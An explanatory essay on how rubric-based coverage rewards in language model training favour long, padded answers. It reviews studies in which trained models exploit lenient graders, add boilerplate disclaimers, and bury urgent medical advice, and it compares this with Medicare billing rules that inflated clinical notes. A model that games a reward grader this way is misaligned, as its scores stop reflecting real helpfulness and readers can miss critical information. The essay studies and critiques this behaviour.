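# How rewarding completeness makes AI-written documents too long, and how to reward relevance instead

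## Coverage, precision and salience

A coverage reward is a training score for language models, equal to the weighted share of listed points that a response contains. The list, called a rubric, is a set of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A grader, usually another model, marks which criteria a response meets, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice or open-ended writing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that production models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 rely on rubric-like criteria. It also describes a typical failure, "verbosity exploitation", in which a model tries to be complete by writing long answers with little substance.

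An invented clinic visit illustrates the problem. A 58-year-old man with high blood pressure started lisinopril, a common drug for it, five weeks ago and has had a dry cough for three weeks. His doctor suspects the drug is causing the cough, replaces it with losartan and orders a blood test in two weeks. One version of the doctor's note has ten statements: those six facts, the man's blood pressure that day, that he has no fever, that his lungs are clear, and that he wants morning appointments.

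The other version has sixty statements. It adds his drug allergies, his smoking history, his family's heart disease, negative answers to questions about every organ system, an appendix operation in 1994, vaccination dates, last year's cholesterol results and the medication list, twice. The change of drug comes in the fiftieth statement.

Suppose the coverage reward uses a rubric of twelve equally weighted criteria. The long note meets all twelve and scores 1.00. The short note omits allergies, smoking and family history, so it meets nine and scores 0.75. The long note's other forty-eight statements do not affect its score, and adding four hundred more would not change it.

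### Recall, precision and F-beta

Recall and precision are standard terms from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Recall is the share of the wanted content that a text contains, and precision is the share of the text's content that is wanted and correct. If the rubric lists everything wanted, the short note has a recall of 9/12, or 0.75, and a precision of 9/10, or 0.90. The long note has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 12/60, or 0.20. With equal weights, the coverage reward equals recall.

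A weakness of recall is that it never falls as a search system returns more documents, and a system can always reach a recall of 1 by returning everything (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, in the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval*, 2009). Buckland and Gey note in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* that, in empirical studies, precision tends to decline as recall increases.

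A plain average of the two does not help much. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a system that returns all of them still averages 50%. The harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number, gives that system 0.02%. F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β is how many times as much a user cares about recall as about precision. C. J. van Rijsbergen, who derived the measure in a textbook chapter called *Evaluation*, defined β exactly as the ratio of precision to recall at which the user would trade a small gain in one for an equal loss in the other. As β grows without limit, the measure approaches recall alone, so a coverage reward corresponds to a user who attaches no importance to precision.

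| β | Short note | Long note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| No limit (recall alone) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The long note scores higher than the short one once β exceeds about 3.4. Some readers do have a β that high. *Evaluation in information retrieval* mentions paralegals and intelligence analysts, who put up with a lot of irrelevant material to avoid missing anything. A lawyer suing over the visit might want all sixty statements, but the doctor who sees the man next month probably does not.

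### How a rubric trains a model

Training favoured long answers before rubrics came into use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from such training. The bias is no longer uniform. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on maths, and four picked the correct answer more often when it was the concise one.

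Rubrics were partly a response to this. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticised preference-based reward models for overfitting surface features such as length, and proposed using explicit criteria instead. A strong model reads a prompt and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model being trained writes sixteen answers to the prompt. A grader (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into one score per answer. They also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give each answer an overall score directly.

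The last step adjusts the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose four draft notes score 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00. The average is 0.75, so the update makes the last note more likely and the first less likely, while the two in the middle contribute nothing to it. The cycle then repeats over thousands of prompts.

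GRPO assigns the same value to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. If a note scores highest because of its line on allergies, the update strengthens the vaccination dates beside that line just as much. Padding in high-scoring answers therefore becomes more common too.

### Why an added sentence never costs anything

The formula, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, is a weighted average:

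coverage reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. If all the weights are positive and every criterion is presence-based, meaning that a response meets it by containing something, then adding a sentence never lowers the reward. The response still contains everything it did before, so no c drops from 1 to 0. If the new sentence meets a further criterion, the reward rises by that criterion's share of the total weight. Otherwise, the reward stays the same.

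This shows only that a useless sentence does not lower the score. Responses grow because the model cannot see the list of criteria. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the model in training receives only the prompt, while the grader also receives the criteria. Any plausible sentence therefore has some chance of meeting a criterion that the response has missed, with no penalty if it doesn't. With twelve equal criteria, a sentence with a one-in-twenty chance of meeting one adds about 0.004 to the score on average, so twenty such sentences add about as much as meeting one criterion.

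Criteria also differ in difficulty, which the formula doesn't account for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study that includes medical rubrics, gives the example that a correct decision about how urgently someone needs care can earn the same score as a reminder to stay hydrated, which takes almost no skill.

That study tested the incentive directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone moved the reward by about one point, so those last two changes are too small to distinguish from noise. An answer could therefore lose its most important recommendation and still score higher if it also named an extra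 item without analysing it.

The formula predicts that correct, relevant material that no criterion covers will earn nothing, but in one of their results it raised the reward in medicine by 22.7 points. Lenient grading is a plausible reason, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders gave credit to answers that only touched on a criterion's general topic. If that is right, real graders reward additions more than is necessary for the argument to hold.

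Rubric writers can have the same effect. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a study of long factual answers, used two different models to draft a rubric each and a third to merge the drafts, so that the final rubric would include what either model had missed. The study capped the rubric's size, but merging still tends to make a list longer.

### What breaks the argument

Positive weights alone do not establish the argument, because a criterion with a positive weight can still reward the absence of a fault. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfall criteria this way. One example, "The response avoids misinformation", has a weight of 0.9. A response meets such a criterion unless it contains a bad sentence. The general formula of Mahmoud and colleagues also allows negative weights for faults, though all the weights in their datasets were positive.

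Such criteria have two limits. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that a rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it might become misleading, bloated or tangential. And when scores are added together, a response can offset a deduction by gaining points elsewhere. In the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, one additional essential point, worth 1.0, more than offsets the deduction for a pitfall. *From Refuse to Richness* applies a stricter check, since its main coverage figure depends on support for every sentence. This rules out invented facts, but would still allow true, irrelevant ones such as the appendix operation in 1994.

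A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each sentence. If that amount is 0.005, adding the one-in-twenty sentence above lowers the total reward, while adding a one-in-ten sentence, worth about 0.008, still raises it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers kept a stable length with a length penalty and grew without bound when it was removed. However, the penalty is the same for necessary and needless sentences, so its effect depends heavily on the size the developer chooses.

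With a precision term in the reward, a statement needs a higher chance of being wanted to be worth adding. F-beta with β = 1 equals twice the number of wanted statements in the note, divided by the note's length plus the length of the list. For the short note that is 18/22, or 0.82. One more statement raises the expected score only if its chance of being wanted exceeds half the current score, here 41%, whereas under the coverage reward any chance above zero is enough.

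When space is limited, adding a sentence to a full note means removing another and losing whatever that one was worth. Every training run has some such limit. Mahmoud and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens per answer and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allowed 8,192, so a ten-statement note could grow a great deal before anything had to be removed.

### Length, redundancy and irrelevance

People often confuse redundancy, irrelevance and length, but they call for different remedies. The second medication list in the long note is redundant because the reader already has that information, even though it may be accurate and useful. The mention of the appendix operation appears only once, but it is irrelevant to a cough. A note on a patient in intensive care may run to several pages without any redundant or irrelevant text. Note bloat, the growth of clinical notes through such text, is therefore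 different from length, although length is much easier to measure than redundancy or irrelevance.

Different scores detect different faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges rate conciseness and relevance separately on a seven-point scale. Padding and repetition counted against conciseness, and off-topic material counted against relevance. Precision detects irrelevant material but can miss repetition. If the scorer counts a repeated fact as wanted content, stating it twice raises precision. Shortening alone may not improve answers much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a training run with half the response limit produced answers that were 42% shorter but hardly any better on criteria written by physicians.

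### What matters to a reader, and what reaches one

Salience is how much a piece of information matters to a particular reader's decision. Rubric weights are a rough substitute for it. Gunjal and colleagues give an essential point 1.0 and an optional point 0.3, so four optional points outweigh an essential one. The weights also stay fixed for each prompt, whereas salience changes with the reader. A pharmacist filling the losartan prescription needs to know the patient's allergies, which the short note leaves out. The doctor at the next visit mostly needs to know why the drug changed and whether anyone has checked the blood test.

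In his chapter, Van Rijsbergen describes an older and stricter idea, which he credits to Cooper. A sentence is "logically relevant" to a question if it belongs to a minimal set of sentences from which the answer follows, meaning that the answer would no longer follow if any sentence were removed. If the question is why this man stopped lisinopril, the date he started it and the onset of the cough would both belong to the set, but his vaccinations would not. Salience is looser because it comes in degrees.

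All of these measures apply to the whole page, but a reader with limited time takes in only part of it. The same chapter, following a 1966 list by Cleverdon, treats the user's effort separately from recall and precision. Search engineers partly account for this effort with "precision at k", which counts only the first k results.

Suppose the next doctor has time to read twenty statements, and the twelve listed points are spread evenly through the long note. The doctor would see four of the points in the long note, but nine in the short note, which they could read in full. The long note still gets the higher coverage reward, even though its reader stops thirty statements before the change of drug and may well renew the lisinopril.

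## A model trained on rubric coverage

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a test of what a coverage reward does to a model's answers. They trained a small language model against long rubrics until its scores rose well above where they started. They then had other models judge its answers against the base model's, once with the rubrics and once without, and got opposite results.

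### Where the rubrics came from

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *RubricHub* how they built the collection that supplied the rubrics. It covers about 110,000 prompts, of which medicine and science each make up 27%. Models wrote the criteria in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted rubrics from the prompt and a sample answer. The pipeline then merged these drafts. Finally, a model studied two of the highest-scoring answers and added criteria for whatever made an answer exceptional instead of merely excellent. This stage never removed any criteria. The project's guidelines recommend 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, but the average medical prompt ended up with more than 30.

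Li and colleagues also tried penalties for faults and dropped them. A model they trained with positive weights alone scored 66.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that also grades answers by rubric, against 63.2 when they included penalties. They attribute the difference to the grader, which was poor at recognising faults. That may be right, but most of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to things an answer should contain, so the benchmark probably favours a model trained on coverage anyway.

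### The experiment

Mahmoud and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with a weak grader and one with a strong grader, and kept all other settings the same.

A grader's strength here means how often it agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed on 92% in both domains. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak ones.

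The team used the panel only for evaluation, to separate two ways a coverage reward can fail. The grader may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit things that matter. To test the grader, panel members marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference from the training grader's marks came from the grader. They also compared answers without a rubric, and any difference from their own verdicts with the rubric pointed to the rubric.

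### When the grader is wrong

The weak grader gave many points by mistake. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. With the weak grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

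The team sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three types that were about equally common. A criterion for the clinic note in the previous section might be "States that the doctor replaced lisinopril with losartan because of the cough."

- A grader may accept part of a compound requirement, for instance the switch without the reason (36% of cases).
- It may credit something the text only implies, for instance when the note mentions the cough and the switch separately and the grader supplies the link (35%).
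- It may accept something on the same topic, such as "adjusted blood pressure medication" (29%).

Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

Other work shows that a flaw in the grader is enough to cause this kind of reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known flaw at a time to a grader, such as a bonus for self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This did not happen in the other two, probably because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to come across it.

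### When the grader is right

A strong grader removes most of these errors, but it did not make the answers better. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to the base model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

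On 432 prompts, both comparisons had a clear majority winner. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these prompts, and the reverse happened on eight.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
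| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and conciseness fell by nearly three times as much. All three judges preferred the base model, each on 68% to 73% of prompts.

The other three runs followed the same pattern. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. These figures seem to be based on GPT-5.4's ratings alone, which would explain why the medical figure differs slightly from the table. Even in science with the strong grader, where quality fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

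### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the result to the contents of the rubrics. They had a model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the grader had to check. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria for 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group for the other 1.1%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
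|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
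| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of listing faults in advance. Hardly anyone writing a rubric for the man with the cough would think to add "does not mention the appendix operation", and a writer who did would still have missed the vaccination dates.

Such a rubric offers little reward for being careful. If training had made the model fail every absence-based criterion, its score would have dropped by about 4.4 points out of 100, because the base model met about half of those criteria and they carry little weight. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points.

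The largest improvement was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. They make up 8.4% of the weight but more than a fifth of the total gain. Specific statements, which require medical knowledge, improved much less but still contributed the most points because they make up half the weight. The model therefore learned to do more than add boilerplate.

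In the same study, the team also put the medical criteria into the base model's prompt. Its answers then earned 75% of the available score by the panel's strict count, which required all three members to agree. Without the criteria, the base model earned 25%, and training with the weak grader never raised that above 38%. Some criteria state the wanted fact outright, so showing them to the model partly gives it the answers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the difficulty was not knowing which points were on the list. Guessing could therefore raise the score, which may help explain why the model added so much.

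### Longer answers and more false claims

During training with the strong grader, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers also contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The team then checked whether these changes correlated with coverage. Hard prompts produce both low scores and many errors, so pooling all the answers would have been misleading. Instead, the team compared each answer with the average for the same prompt over eight points in training. Within prompts, presence-based satisfaction correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20). Absence-based satisfaction had almost no correlation with length or the number of claims.

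Presence-based satisfaction also had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the error rate, the share of claims that were false. Answers that covered more were therefore no less accurate per claim, but they made more claims, so a patient reading one has more false statements to notice.

The judges' instructions based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 1 for five or more. An answer that got longer would therefore lose points even if the share of wrong claims stayed the same. The falls in factual correctness and conciseness may both be largely due to the answers' greater length.

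### How well the evidence supports the explanation

Judges with the rubric disagreed with judges without it, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the imbalance between presence-based and absence-based criteria caused the disagreement. As a next step, they suggest testing this directly by training one model on the original rubrics and another on rebalanced ones.

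They trained only once per setting, so a lucky or unlucky run could have shifted the numbers. The model was also small, but they repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points. Those runs used the weak grader, so they show that it also fails with larger models, but not whether a larger model trained with a good grader would also write worse answers.

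The judges were models too. The panel's marks agreed reasonably well with those of medical and science experts, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure (macro-F1). But that check covered only whether an answer met a given criterion, not which of two answers was better, and no doctor compared the trained model's answers with the base model's.

Their instructions were not neutral either. The prompt for judging without a rubric called for separate ratings of conciseness and relevance, and for a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so some movement towards the base model is unsurprising. I put more weight on the direction of the result than on the 78.4% figure.

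The team also tried the trained model on HealthBench's prompts, where the harm was smaller. Answers became 1.7 times as long, conciseness fell by 1.38 points, and overall quality fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which are 76.1% presence-based. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on them and the judges didn't see them. The different prompts are a more likely reason, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether balanced rubrics would help.

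### Repeating the experiment in medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a replication and fixes several of these weaknesses. It trained newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three runs for each setting and different graders and judges. It also measured quality differently, using a separate set of HealthBench criteria that doctors wrote about whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. These criteria were not used in training, and the study calls the score on them "appropriateness".

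Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became about four times as long. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to 911.

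The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, measured a fall of 28 points, but a judge from the same family as the training grader measured only 8. In comparisons without any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The trained model did worse with all these judges, so the original study's result is unlikely to be a fluke.

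Most of the damage also came early. In a repeat of the runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Stopping early can limit grader failure, but it would have helped much less here than with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, where the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 before declining.

One comparison suggests that the rubrics do less harm when a developer uses them only to select answers. The study also trained the small model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric, and appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, a stronger model, wrote those samples, so the gain may come mostly from imitating it. Still, selecting the best of six ordinary answers by rubric score evidently did not do the damage that 300 steps of training against those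 scores did.

### Missing criteria or added scores?

The two studies give different causes. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to adding up the scores for individual criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points. To test this, the second study grouped the existing criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. In a further version, ProRubric, a model rewrote each group as a short description and added a condition that would void its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

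The study also tested the rival explanation, although it does not describe the test that way. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward for the 4B medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
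| Criteria added up, plus one on relevance | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus one on relevance | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and the extra criterion recovered 8.2, so both explanations appear to be partly right. The evidence for missing criteria is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria in the test. The grader also applied it unreliably. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the grader had failed on this criterion, about half of the failures were unwarranted. Even so, adding the criterion did not reduce coverage as measured by the main judge.

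No version returned to the untrained model's 54.1. With both changes, answers still averaged 9,200 characters, about three times the original length. Credit for separate groups still adds up, so a model can gain by writing more.

Changing the weights alone did not work. The study tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave duplicates and formatting no weight, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness ended at 25.3. These changes are fairly close to the rebalancing that Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. However, only 2.6% of the criteria became penalties, so the study hardly tests a rubric that puts substantial weight on what a response should leave out.

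### Outside medicine

Mahmoud and colleagues had already found a milder decline in science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extended the comparison to general dialogue and writing. It graded answers to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The average score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

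Unlike the others, the science rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria per question, included penalties, and mostly asked for derivations, which a model cannot supply by naming a term. Answers still became less focused, so a short rubric with some penalties is not enough to prevent this.

The judges disagreed on whether the science answers became worse overall. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it could decide. Both may still have seen the same faults. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked for redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers that it had preferred, against 35% to 42% of the untrained ones. It evidently considered the completeness worth the length, as a reader with a high β would. Its instructions had told it to consider unnecessary length, which suggests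 that such an instruction is not enough to make a judge prefer the shorter answer.

Readers of long research answers often want breadth, so these answers are a natural place to look for the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on RubricHub's science prompts and tested them on ResearchQA, a set of research questions drawn from survey articles. A stronger judge's score for their largest model rose to 67.5%, then fell about 22 points by step 600, while the weak grader used in training kept giving it high scores. Late in training, every answer ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Both judges used the rubric, so the failure came from the weak grader rather than from missing criteria.

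Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick reliably raised the reward. Hiding about half the criteria raised the average ResearchQA score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing the rubrics before training, since a method like this leaves their defects in place.

On the same benchmark, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that ordinary coverage training raised the score from 51.8 to 62.9, slightly more than ProRubric did. Its runs lasted 300 steps and used a different grader. For questions that call for a broad survey, a coverage reward may be closer to what the reader wants, if the grader is good enough and training stops in time.

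Writing is the clearest exception. Both judges preferred the trained model in nearly every pair, although the writing rubrics were about as long as the medical ones and also consisted of positive criteria. The study suggests that models may work extra material into the writing instead of appending it, but does not test this. A long list of wanted points can evidently improve some kinds of text, but nobody has yet shown what distinguishes those kinds from medical answers.

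## American clinical notes under billing rules that counted items

From 1995 to 2020, American doctors worked under a payment rule that resembled a coverage reward. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for an ordinary visit according to its level, and the level depended partly on how many items the doctor's note contained. In 2021, Medicare stopped counting most of those items for office visits, so researchers can compare notes written when extra items could raise doctors' pay with notes written afterwards.

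### How a note set the payment

Medicare had reason to want requirements that could be counted, because auditors found that well-intentioned physicians could code identical services up to two levels apart, according to *HCFA's E/M Documentation Guidelines* (HCFA then ran Medicare). The 1995 guidelines described the levels of examination only in general terms. The 1997 version set the number of findings required for each level, partly to give auditors specific criteria, according to AAPC, an association of medical coders.

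Doctors did not have to follow the guidelines when writing notes, but the agency and the American Medical Association (AMA) warned in CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995) that reviewers would use the guidelines to check claims after payment. Doctors whose notes fell short therefore risked losing the payment.

The level of most visits depended on three components: the history, the examination and the medical decision-making. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020), from the agency's successor, gives the counts. A history could include eight kinds of detail about the present illness, such as its location or duration. It could also cover symptoms in fourteen body systems and the patient's past, family and social history. For a returning patient in a doctor's office, the counts worked like this:

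| Visit level | Details of the illness | Body systems asked about | Past, family and social history | Examination findings (1997 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | None | None | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 | None | 6 or more |
| 4 | 4 or more | 2 to 9 | 1 item | 12 or more |
| 5 | 4 or more | 10 or more | 1 item from each of 2 areas | 2 in each of 9 body areas |

A history had to meet every count in its row. Decision-making had a separate scale based on the number of problems, the information reviewed and the risk to the patient. The doctor could bill for a level only if two of the three components reached it.

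Payment therefore rose in steps, and an extra item added nothing to the payment unless it completed a step. Unlike the models in the training experiments, doctors could also read the list, so in principle they could stop once they had enough items.

CMS guarded against padding by requiring that a service be medically necessary, and the guide told doctors not to choose a billing level by the volume of their documentation. This worked somewhat like an absence-based criterion, but applying it took clinical judgement, which counting body systems did not require.

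### One visit at two levels

A note could reach a higher level in few words, as the one for the man with the cough shows. Its short version gives three details of the illness: the cough is dry, it has lasted three weeks, and it began after he started lisinopril. If a reviewer accepts "no fever" as the one question about symptoms, the history reaches level 3. The examination, which records only his blood pressure and clear lungs, reaches level 2.

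His doctor's decision-making probably reaches level 4. CMS's risk table rates treatment side effects and prescription drug management as moderate risk, and the doctor has two problems to consider, the cough and the blood pressure. Since two components must reach a level for the visit to be billed at that level, the note supports a level 3 visit.

Now suppose the doctor adds that the cough is worse at night, that the man has no shortness of breath or chest pain, and that he has never smoked. The history now has four details, which the Texas Medical Association lists as a requirement for levels 4 and 5. It also covers two more body systems and one item of social history. Both the history and the decision-making reach level 4, so the doctor can bill for the better-paid visit even though the diagnosis, the new drug and the blood test are the same.

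Some of these additions are medically useful, since shortness of breath would matter in a man with a cough. But once the doctor had covered the system related to the complaint, the count did not distinguish useful questions from useless ones, so "no joint pain" would have counted as much as "no chest pain".

The sixty-statement note already includes negative answers about every organ system and a family history, so one more detail about the cough would bring its history to level 5. A full examination would bring a second component to level 5, even though the doctor's decision would be no harder. Only the requirement of medical necessity would then prevent the doctor from billing a drug-induced cough at the highest level.

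### Templates and guesswork

The guidelines did not require long notes. A doctor could record the relevant answers and then write that all other systems were negative. CMS also let doctors refer to an earlier list of symptoms instead of writing it again. By 2020, when an office patient returned, doctors could record mainly what had changed in the history and examination.

Templates made longer notes easier to write. A template is prepared text that the record software inserts in a note, often with test results or a medication list from elsewhere in the record. A doctor who builds one to meet the highest billing level can use it at every visit without working out which items that day's bill requires. Copying the previous note also carries over its items. Either way, the doctor must spend time to remove text but hardly any to include it.

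Clinicians still describe their notes in terms of billing rules. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians at an American teaching hospital and observed their work for about 100 hours. One surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another had tried to satisfy every financial and legal requirement in the hospital's standard templates, including a minimum number of body systems in the examination. This surgeon found it arbitrary that the skin counted only if it was listed as a separate system.

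Many of the clinicians did not know exactly what billing required. Some wrongly believed that certain services needed notes organised by body system. One surgeon recorded the depth of removed tissue because the hospital's coders insisted on it, despite being fairly sure that no rule required it. Doctors could read the official list, but in practice these clinicians worked without knowing what would earn credit, much like the model in training.

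The fieldwork took place between September 2024 and February 2025. Medicare had already dropped the counts for hospital visits in January 2023, so the template was still in use after the rule it was designed to meet had ended. The study covers one department, and the interviewers asked directly about the causes of overlong notes. It is good evidence of why clinicians think they write so much, but it cannot show how much of the text is due to billing.

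### How much notes grew

The most detailed measurements come from Oregon Health & Science University. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.7 million notes on office visits between 2009 and 2018, written by 6,228 people in 46 specialties. The notes covered a random sample of 200,000 patients who had made at least two primary care visits there. The median note grew 60%, from 401 to 642 words.

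The team measured redundancy by comparing each note with the previous one the same author had written about the same patient. Software aligned the two texts and calculated the share of the newer note's words that appeared in the same order in the older one. They could do this for about a million notes. Median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

Multiplying the medians suggests that repeated words in a typical note rose from about 190 to about 380, while new words rose only from about 210 to 265. Repetition would then account for roughly three quarters of the added length. This is approximate because the two medians come from different sets of notes.

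The software also recorded how text entered a note, although these data covered only 2017 and 2018. In 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the text in an average note, while clinicians typed 29.4% and copied 14.7%. Templates contributed nearly four times as much text as copying, which people usually blame for note bloat. Notes with more templated or copied text were longer and more redundant.

After adjusting for the year, author, specialty and number of earlier visits, Rule and colleagues also found that notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits, which pay less. Billing rules that counted items would produce this difference, but patients with more complicated problems would also need longer notes and higher-level visits. The study did not measure how ill the patients were, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

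The growth over time is harder to attribute to payment, because the counts stayed nearly the same throughout the decade. Even at a given billing level, notes grew by 2.4% a year. Adding text may have become easier while the reward stayed constant. The hospital had used the same record software since 2005 and 2006, but its users had years to build up templates and old notes to copy. The study lacks the data on text sources before 2017 needed to test this explanation.

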